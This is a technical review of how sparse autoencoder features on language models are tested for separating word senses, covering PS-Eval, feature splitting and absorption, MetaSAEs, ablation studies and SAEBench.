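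*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports only 364 single-token features across all twelve layers of GPT-2 small, 91% of them in the first layer. The paper gives their prevalence as 1.48%, but that is the twelve-layer total divided by the number of features in one layer. Single-token features make up 0.12% of all 294,912 features.

Cho and colleagues define a word feature much more strictly. At least 12 of a feature's 20 strongest activations must be on the same complete word, and the second strongest activation must be at least 30% weaker than the strongest. The last condition is odd, because a feature that responded equally strongly to every "bank" would fail it. They found roughly 33 word features in the last eleven layers combined. The true number in the middle layers is probably well above that, but it's unclear how far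 above.

Comparing a feature's direction with a token's input vector helps check whether the feature represents word form rather than meaning. The directions of single-token features had an average cosine similarity of 0.67 with the input vector of their token, compared with 0.39 for other features. If the top feature on both uses of "bank" points in nearly the same direction as the input vector for "bank", it is probably a word feature. The check works best in early layers, since the similarity decreases with depth.

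Features tied to surface details also cause problems outside word-sense tests. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports that 30% to 78% of its top-ranked features, depending on the model and dataset, relied heavily on a few tokens. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, give the example of a feature that is active on "wait" both when a model reconsiders its reasoning and in the sentence "Please wait by the entrance".

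Wang and colleagues blame the training objective, which rewards an SAE for reconstructing every detail of each token. They drew 1,000 features at random and checked whether the contexts that activated each one most strongly shared a concept that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain. For an ordinary SAE, 17.2% of features passed, compared with 34.8% for an SAE trained on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. Averaging helps little with PS-Eval, though, because it blends the target word with everything around it.

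Dooms and Wilhelm's solution suits the test better. They give the SAE a table with one learned vector $\boldsymbol{\ell}_t$ for each token *t*, and add it to the reconstruction:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \boldsymbol{\ell}_t + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The table represents whatever is common to all uses of the token, so the features can represent context instead. They can still respond to the token, since the encoder receives the full activation, but training encourages this less. In these SAEs, fewer than 5% of features responded strongly to any single token on its own. The encoder works as before, so PS-Eval could run on them unchanged, but nobody seems to have tried this. A higher J than for an ordinary SAE with the same L0 would be good evidence that word features had been obscuring the senses.

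### Rescoring the false positives

A shared top feature in a different-meaning pair may be a correct word feature, so PS-Eval's false positives are of several kinds. An experimenter can sort them by looking at where else the feature is active:

| The shared top feature is active on | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| This word in all its senses, and few other words | Word feature |
| Synonyms of both senses | Mixture of two concepts |
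| Synonyms of one sense only | Feature for one sense that is wrongly active on the other |
| Many unrelated words | General signal, such as position or part of speech |

Only the second and third rows are clear failures to separate meanings. For a word feature, the next step is to exclude it and check whether the strongest remaining features separate the senses. The feature has to be excluded from same-meaning pairs as well, or specificity will rise just because matches were removed only from the different-meaning pairs. If J rises along with specificity, the SAE had separated the senses, but the top-feature rule failed to detect it.

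Some false positives will still be real failures. If an SAE has a feature for "bank" but none that distinguish its financial sense from its river sense, it has captured the word but not its meaning in context.

### Adding synonyms and unrelated words to WiC

Two 2026 studies by Karne suggest that SAE features can match across texts with no written words in common. *One Language, Two Scripts* compared Serbian sentences written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. In Gemma 3 models, the active features for the two versions of a sentence had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* compared English sentences with Russian paraphrases and found an overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences.

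Both studies read the features at the last token of the sentence, so they measure what the model has gathered about a whole sentence. They don't show that the features on "bank" and "lender" match. For that, WiC needs the two conditions it lacks. The steps below adapt Ait Hou and Hwa's procedure:

1. Find the WordNet sense of each WiC sentence by looking the sentence up in WordNet. Hauer and Kondrak could do this for both sentences in about half of WiC's test pairs.
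2. List the other words that WordNet gives for that sense, and keep those that are a single token in the model being tested.
3. For each synonym, find sentences in SemCor that use it in the right sense. Ait Hou and Hwa required at least three.
4. For the unrelated-word condition, pair each WiC sentence with one for a different target word of the same part of speech. This needs no new sentences.
5. Put every sentence into PS-Eval's template.
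6. Calculate how often the top features match in each of the four conditions, and resample by word to estimate the uncertainty.

The match rate for unrelated words measures how often two uses have the same top feature when they share neither word nor meaning. If it is high, a few general features are the top features for many different words.

Bloom's SAE matches in 94% of same-meaning pairs and 62% of different-meaning pairs. Suppose it also matched in 20% of synonym pairs and 10% of unrelated pairs (both figures are invented). Sharing a meaning would then raise the match rate by 32 points when the word is the same and by 10 points when it isn't. The lexical contribution ratio would be 0.50, but it assumes that the effects of sharing a word and sharing a meaning are additive, and here they aren't. Reporting all four rates is better.

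An SAE might separate word senses and still have a low match rate for synonyms. Some synonyms are only roughly equivalent, and the SAE might have separate features for "bank" and "lender" that each respond to the right sense of their own word. Comparing whole activation patterns as well as top features would reveal any weaker features the two words share.

High match rates for synonyms could come from a shared topic, since sentences about banks and lenders both tend to mention money. A substitution test can check this by replacing "space" in the sentence about teeth with "gap", then with an unrelated noun such as "song", and comparing the top features. If all three words have the same top feature, that feature depends on the rest of the sentence.

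## What separated senses do and do not show about monosemantic features

Suppose an SAE has a J of 0.6 on PS-Eval, far above what shuffled labels or a random encoder would give. It is tempting to conclude that its features are monosemantic. That doesn't follow, because J is evidence about four different claims and supports some much better than others:

| Claim | Direct evidence | What a high J adds |
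|---|---|---|
| The model's activations differ with the sense of the word | A probe on the raw activations | Strong support |
| The SAE's features, taken together, keep that difference | A probe on all the features | Strong support |
| A single feature stands for a sense | One feature that is active on nearly every use of that sense and on no other use of the word | Partial support |
| Each feature has only one meaning | A check of everything that activates the feature | None |

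An SAE's only input is the activation, so if its top feature changes with the word's sense, the difference was present in the activation and the features preserved it. A low J is much weaker evidence against either claim, because the difference may lie in features ranked below the top one.

J is weaker evidence of whether one feature stands for a sense, because an SAE with several outer-space features can still get every pair right if the two uses in every same-meaning WiC pair share a top feature.

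### Mixed features can pass and accurate ones can fail

One feature could be active on both spaceflight and beetles, and another on gaps. Together they would classify every "space" pair correctly, so J for that word would be 1, even though the first feature is polysemantic. Pairs for "beetle" wouldn't reveal this either, because they only compare uses of "beetle" with each other. To detect it, an experimenter would have to look at the feature's activations across ordinary text.

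Conversely, an SAE might divide the outer-space sense among several accurate features, such as ones for spacewalks, satellites, telescopes and rockets. If each of the four is the top feature in a quarter of the uses, two random uses share a top feature only a quarter of the time. Recall is then 0.25, so even with a perfect specificity of 1, J is 0.25. That is lower than the 0.32 of Joseph Bloom's SAE, which fails to separate most different-meaning pairs.

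This is feature splitting, and it becomes more common as SAEs grow. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, describe it as a side effect of pursuing better reconstruction. More features reduce reconstruction error, but many of the new ones are too specialised to be useful. They propose an SAE with two levels instead. Each broad feature has its own small SAE, whose narrow features can be active only when the broad one is.

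One SAE for Gemma 2 2B has a broad feature for marriage and narrower features for divorce, engagement and weddings. If a word-sense test compared broad features, two uses of a word in the same sense could match even when their narrow features differ, so feature splitting would no longer count as an error. But a broad feature might also represent a word, with narrower features for its senses. One of the printed examples for the marriage features is Bridal Falls, a place on a Canadian highway, which suggests that word form plays some part.

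Feature absorption also lowers recall. It can happen whenever one concept implies another. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a feature for tokens that start with S and another for the token "short". Since "short" always starts with S, activating both features is redundant, and the SAE becomes sparser if the "short" feature includes the first-letter information and the general feature stays inactive on that token. The general feature then activates on, say, 95% of tokens that start with S and misses an arbitrary 5%.

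A general outer-space feature could similarly fail to activate in some sentences about outer space. If a feature for astronauts absorbed it, the general feature would be inactive in the spacewalk sentence but active in a sentence about distant galaxies. PS-Eval would then record a mismatch between two uses of the same sense.

An experimenter could look for such holes by adapting Karvonen and colleagues' procedure:

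1. Train a probe on the raw activations to tell outer space from gaps.
2. Find the few SAE features that do this job best.
3. Collect new sentences where the probe is right but those features miss the sense.
4. In those sentences, look for another active feature that accounts for a large part of the activation along the probe's direction. The original procedure requires at least 40%.

In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, absorption worsened as SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, though only slightly for the Matryoshka SAE, a design that learns broad and narrow features together. Accuracy on PS-Eval improved over a similar range of sizes. The two results are compatible if larger SAEs gain more specificity than they lose in recall. Absorption also decreases as L0 rises, so PS-Eval's default SAE, with 531 active features, may show less of it than the sparser SAEs that most researchers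 use.

Even an SAE with one feature for every true concept can activate the wrong feature most strongly. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example with three concepts in a two-dimensional activation. One concept has a dimension to itself and a strength of 0.5. The other two have strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 but point in opposite directions along the remaining dimension, so they mostly cancel and leave 0.2. The SAE's features have strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the weakest concept has the strongest feature. Under the paper's assumptions, this SAE is optimal for reconstruction. If the concept with a strength of 1.0 were the word's sense, the top-feature rule would miss it.

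### Topic and grammar

A feature for text about spaceflight might be active on every word of the astronaut sentence, including "the". If it is also the top feature on "space", PS-Eval counts this as a success, even though the feature doesn't represent a sense of the word. This is hard to detect with dictionary examples because topic and sense nearly always change together.

New sentences can test whether a feature follows the topic or the word's sense. In "The astronaut left a space between the two bolts", the topic is spaceflight but "space" means a gap. If the top feature on "space" matches the one from the spacewalk sentence, it follows the topic, and if it matches the one from the sentence about teeth, it follows the sense.

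Grammar can have the same effect even when both uses are nouns. People write "a space" for a gap but "in space" for the region beyond the atmosphere. A feature that distinguishes countable nouns from uncountable ones could separate these uses without representing either meaning. Sentences about "the space between galaxies" and "the space around Jupiter" would help control for this, since both use "the".

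### Training that separates merged senses

Nothing in the usual training loss penalises a feature for covering two senses. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, added such a penalty by training a small second SAE alongside the main one. The second SAE takes the main SAE's feature directions as input and tries to rebuild each one from a few directions of its own. An "Einstein" feature, for example, might decompose into directions for "scientist", "German" and "famous person". If $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i$ is the rebuilt version of direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, the penalty for feature *i* is

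$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i - \hat{\mathbf{d}}_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

It is close to 1 when the second SAE reconstructs the direction well and close to 0 when the second SAE reconstructs it poorly. The main SAE therefore learns directions that are harder to build from shared parts.

Levinson tested this on GPT-2 large, with 20,480 features and an L0 of 64. A language model described each feature, and a judge used the description to tell real examples of the feature's activity from altered ones. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. The jointly trained SAE scored higher on 51.6% of matched features, so the typical feature hardly changed.

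The other main result is a 7.5% drop in co-occurrence. Levinson measures this by averaging the absolute value of φ, the correlation between two features being active, over all pairs of features. The average fell from 0.00227 to about 0.00210. Four other ordinary SAEs averaged 0.00215, and compared with those the drop is about 2%, assuming they were otherwise trained and measured in the same way.

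The examples of separated senses are more striking. The numbers in brackets are description scores:

| Word | Feature in the ordinary SAE | Features after joint training |
|---|---|---|
| too | both senses (0.73) | "too hot" (0.68); "me too" (0.17) |
| cookies | both senses (0.49) | baking (0.55); web browsers (0.35 and 0.54) |
| flash | sudden event (0.60) | sudden event (0.36); Adobe Flash (0.73) |

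The "flash" example is the most convincing because it produced a feature for a rare sense, and that feature's description predicts its activity well. The "too" example is weaker. The original feature's description mentions only excess, and it scored higher than either new description. The "me too" feature's description scored 0.17, which means it barely predicts when the feature is active. The two uses of "too" also differ in grammar, since one comes before an adjective and the other usually ends a sentence.

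The published correlations also show that the separation is incomplete. If φ is known between the original feature *s* and each of two new features, the correlation between the new ones can't be lower than

$$\varphi_{12} \geq \varphi_{1s}\,\varphi_{2s} - \sqrt{(1-\varphi_{1s}^2)(1-\varphi_{2s}^2)}$$

For "cookies", the baking feature has a φ of 0.741 with the original and one of the web features has a φ of 0.875 with it, so their correlation with each other must be at least 0.32. If they were active equally often, they would share at least about a third of their tokens. For the two "too" features, the minimum correlation is 0.14. The senses may still differ in which feature is stronger, but these features don't divide either word's uses cleanly between them.

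Levinson found these cases by searching for features that had split, so we can't tell from them how often joint training separates senses. The "cookies" and "flash" examples also come from SAEs for Gemma 2 9B that had not finished training. The web sense of "cookies" now has two features, which could lower recall on a word-sense test. GPT-2 large uses the same tokenizer as GPT-2 small, so an experimenter could run PS-Eval's pairs on the ordinary and jointly trained SAEs without changing the filter. If J were higher for the jointly trained SAEs, that would be much better evidence that joint training separates senses than three chosen words are.

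### Whether the model uses the separated senses

A feature can track a sense without influencing what the model predicts. Researchers test for this influence by changing part of the activation and measuring the effect on the output.

For 53 words, Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activations of selected MLP neurons in GPT-2 with their averages at the target word, in every layer. They measured the change in perplexity, which rises when the model gives the actual text a lower probability. Specificity here means the size of the difference between the perplexity changes for the two senses.

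| Neurons replaced | Specificity | Change on sense A | Change on sense B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense B | 2.52 | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Selective for sense A | 0.66 | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Random | 0.32 | −0.64 | −0.32 |
| Sense-blind | 0.24 | −0.07 | +0.17 |

The paper's main result is that replacing sense-selective neurons is 6.6 times as specific as replacing sense-blind ones. That figure averages two very different results, 0.66 and 2.52. The effect is clear for sense B. For sense A, replacing random neurons changed perplexity more than replacing selective ones did, though in the opposite direction.

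Replacing sense-selective neurons also changed the model's whole output distribution three to five times as much as replacing the other groups in models of up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models with 12 to 13 billion. The changes were tiny in absolute terms, which Ait Hou and Hwa attribute to the small number of neurons involved.

Ait Hou and Hwa also compared the groups of neurons on two practical tasks. On CoarseWSD-20, classifiers identified the sense with 89.8% accuracy using the most selective quarter of neurons, 88.3% using all neurons and 83.6% using sense-blind ones. The sense-blind neurons evidently do carry information about sense on this dataset, although uneven numbers of each sense may account for some of their score. On Ait Hou and Hwa's own SemCor data, the same kind of classifier had 91.1% accuracy with selective neurons and 41.9% with sense-blind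 ones.

The other task was model editing with ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer. Ait Hou and Hwa tried to change the model's prediction for one sense of a word without disturbing the other. Restricting the edit to sense-selective neurons raised the selectivity score from 0.519 to 0.540. The improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.002) but small, and editing only sense-blind neurons still scored 0.512.

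**Removing concepts through an SAE.** The experiments above involve neurons, so they don't show that SAE features for senses would have similar effects. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* tests SAE features, but on parts of speech, named entities, news topics, emotions and encyclopedia categories. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to make Gemma 2 2B fail on one category without hurting its performance on the others. Their score is the drop in accuracy or confidence on the target category minus the average drop on the rest.

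Their own method, APP, estimates the probability that a given activation strength came from the target category and weakens the activation in proportion to that probability. With APP, removing a category through an SAE was more selective than removing it through the model's neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. For named entities, the accuracy score rose from 0.079 with neurons to 0.507 with one of the larger SAEs. An older method, which also weakens activations only partly, did better with SAEs than with neurons in all 40 comparisons.

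The 40 comparisons come from four SAEs, five datasets and two measures, so they are far from independent. Both exceptions involve the same SAE on parts of speech.

When Fereidouni and colleagues instead set the most active features for a category to zero, SAEs did better in only 19 of 40 comparisons. On parts of speech, the accuracy score was exactly 0 for all four SAEs, so the target category lost no more accuracy than the others. If each selected feature had served only one part of speech, removing the features for that part of speech should have hurt it most. The advantage of SAEs with APP therefore depends on differences in how strongly features respond to each category, and is compatible with many features serving several categories.

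### An equivalent test for sense features

For word senses, the experimenter could choose one feature for each sense using half of the labelled sentences and change those features in the other half. To weaken or strengthen feature *i* without altering anything else, add only the change to the original activation:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (f_i' - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Replacing the activation with the SAE's full reconstruction would also introduce the reconstruction error, which could change the predictions by itself.

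Removing a sense feature at "space" may have little effect because later tokens can still get information directly from "astronauts" through attention. A more informative test would swap the features in the astronaut sentence, setting the outer-space feature to zero and giving the gap feature the strength it has in the teeth sentence. The experimenter would then check whether words associated with gaps become more likely.

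The test needs several comparisons:

- the same swap with random features of similar strength
- a swap along the difference between the average raw activations for the two senses, to see whether the SAE adds anything
- the reverse swap in the teeth sentence
- removal of the outer-space feature from ordinary text that doesn't contain "space"

Removing the feature can help test whether it has a single meaning. If the model then gets worse at predicting text about beetles, the feature does more than represent outer space.

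### Word senses and the standard benchmark

SAEBench, the suite from Karvonen and colleagues, has eight evaluations:

| Evaluation | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a feature and predict its activity |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features identify a labelled concept |
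| Feature absorption | How often first-letter features have holes |
| RAVEL | Whether changing features alters one fact, such as the country Paris is in, but leaves related facts alone |
| Unlearning | Whether changing features removes knowledge of dangerous biology and little else |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing features for one concept, such as gender, corrects a biased classifier |
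| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the features for one class affects only that class |

None of them compares two senses of a word. RAVEL is closest in design to the swap described above, and sparse probing is closest to PS-Eval.

ReLU SAEs do worse than newer designs on most of these evaluations, but PS-Eval ranks ReLU first. Karvonen and colleagues found one exception among SAEs with 65,000 features, where ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 did best when the probe could use only one feature. PS-Eval is also based on one feature, and its ReLU SAE is in the same L0 range. The two results may therefore agree, and PS-Eval's ranking may not hold for sparser SAEs.

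SAEBench also has problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin found that SCR and TPP scores both got worse during training when the tests removed 500 features. Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. Eleven of them scored higher on SCR than a perfect SAE that returned the true features, and the standard TPP score had no correlation with how well the SAEs recovered the true directions. Sparse probing did much better, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.76 for single features, but nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on its easiest version.

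PS-Eval should go through the same checks, and it could easily fail the one that uses a perfect SAE. Suppose an artificial word has one true feature for its form and one for each of its two senses. If the form feature is always the strongest, a perfect SAE has a J of 0, while an imperfect SAE that merges the form feature with each sense feature has a J of 1.

Checking J during training is easier because Karvonen and colleagues kept copies of their TopK and ReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B from several stages of training. An experimenter could filter the word pairs for Gemma's tokenizer and then run them on each copy.

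### SAEs for untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. These models can't predict text, yet in many settings their SAEs got automated interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs from the trained models. But the random models' features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while the trained models' features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

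Karvonen and colleagues later compared SAEs for trained and random versions of Pythia 1B. The SAEs for the trained model scored clearly higher on most of their evaluations, with TPP as the exception, so the problem affects some measures much more than others.

A word-sense test should be one of the better ways to tell a trained model from a random one. If the features in a random model mostly identify tokens, "space" will have the same top feature in nearly every sentence, and J will be close to 0. It may not be exactly 0, because even random attention layers mix in information from the surrounding words, and sentences that use a word in the same sense tend to share vocabulary. The most useful control is the model in which Heap and colleagues randomised every layer but kept the trained input vectors, because "astronaut" and "orbit" still have related vectors in that model. Its J would estimate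 how much separation comes from nearby words without any learned processing.

A random encoder on a trained model is a baseline for measuring what SAE training adds. To measure what the language model's training adds, the baseline is an ordinary SAE on a random model.

### When mixed features are efficient

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* argues that an SAE can have mixed features because they are efficient, even if its training worked perfectly. Rate is L0, and distortion is the reconstruction error. Polysemanticity is a measure of how far each feature's direction is from the nearest true concept:

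$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(1 - \max_{\ell}\cos^2(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{v}_\ell)\right)$$

Here *m* is the number of features and $\mathbf{v}_\ell$ is the direction of concept $\ell$. P is 0 if every feature lines up with one concept.

In the paper's toy model, concepts are at right angles to each other and are either present or absent. In a monosemantic SAE, each concept that is present either requires one active feature or adds one unit of error. A mixed feature can cover two concepts with one active feature. When there are too few features to give each concept its own, replacing a feature for concept B with a mixture of A and B lowers the error if B occurs with A more often than without it.

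A single use of "space" almost never means both outer space and a gap, so the theory gives little reason to expect a feature that mixes those two senses. But the outer-space sense usually occurs in text about spaceflight, so the theory does predict features that mix the sense with its topic. PS-Eval can't detect this mixing and may even give such features higher scores. The sentence about the astronaut's bolts would be a better test.

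The toy model is much simpler than a language model, and Mencattini and colleagues say their results concern general principles rather than real SAEs. They also use the theory to judge SAEBench's measures. With tighter limits on L0 and error, the best possible SAE can't become less polysemantic, so they expect a good measure to give worse scores to SAEs with lower L0 and lower error. For TopK SAEs on Gemma, automated interpretability scores moved in the opposite direction in 89% of comparisons and sparse probing scores did so in 35%, where 50% would be chance.

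This is a questionable test, because the theorem concerns the best possible SAE at each limit, while the comparisons use trained SAEs that may not be the best possible. One SAE can have a lower L0, a lower error and cleaner features because it is larger or better trained. Karvonen and colleagues found that both reconstruction and automated interpretability generally improve with size. The 89% might therefore reflect a real improvement in the features.

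### How useful is such a narrow test?

Mencattini and colleagues suggest that measuring polysemanticity in real models may require data with controlled meanings. Word-sense datasets already provide this. They contain thousands of human-labelled examples in which the word stays the same while its meaning changes, and they can be scored without a language model as a judge. If a probe finds a sense in the raw activations but not in the SAE's features, the SAE has lost something that people can name. Most other evaluations can't identify a failure so specifically.

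A drawback of PS-Eval is that it covers few of an SAE's features. An SAE with a perfect score has at most 1,668 different top features, one for each same-meaning pair and two for each different-meaning pair. That is 7% of the 24,576 features in the default SAE, and repeated words make the real number smaller. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their own labelled tests also examine only a fraction of each SAE's features.

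The tested features are also an unusual selection because they are the ones that activate most strongly on common nouns and a few verbs. Researchers often want SAEs to find features for concepts such as deception or flattery, which may extend over whole passages and not correspond to any single word. An SAE could separate every sense of "space" and still have no usable feature for deception or flattery.
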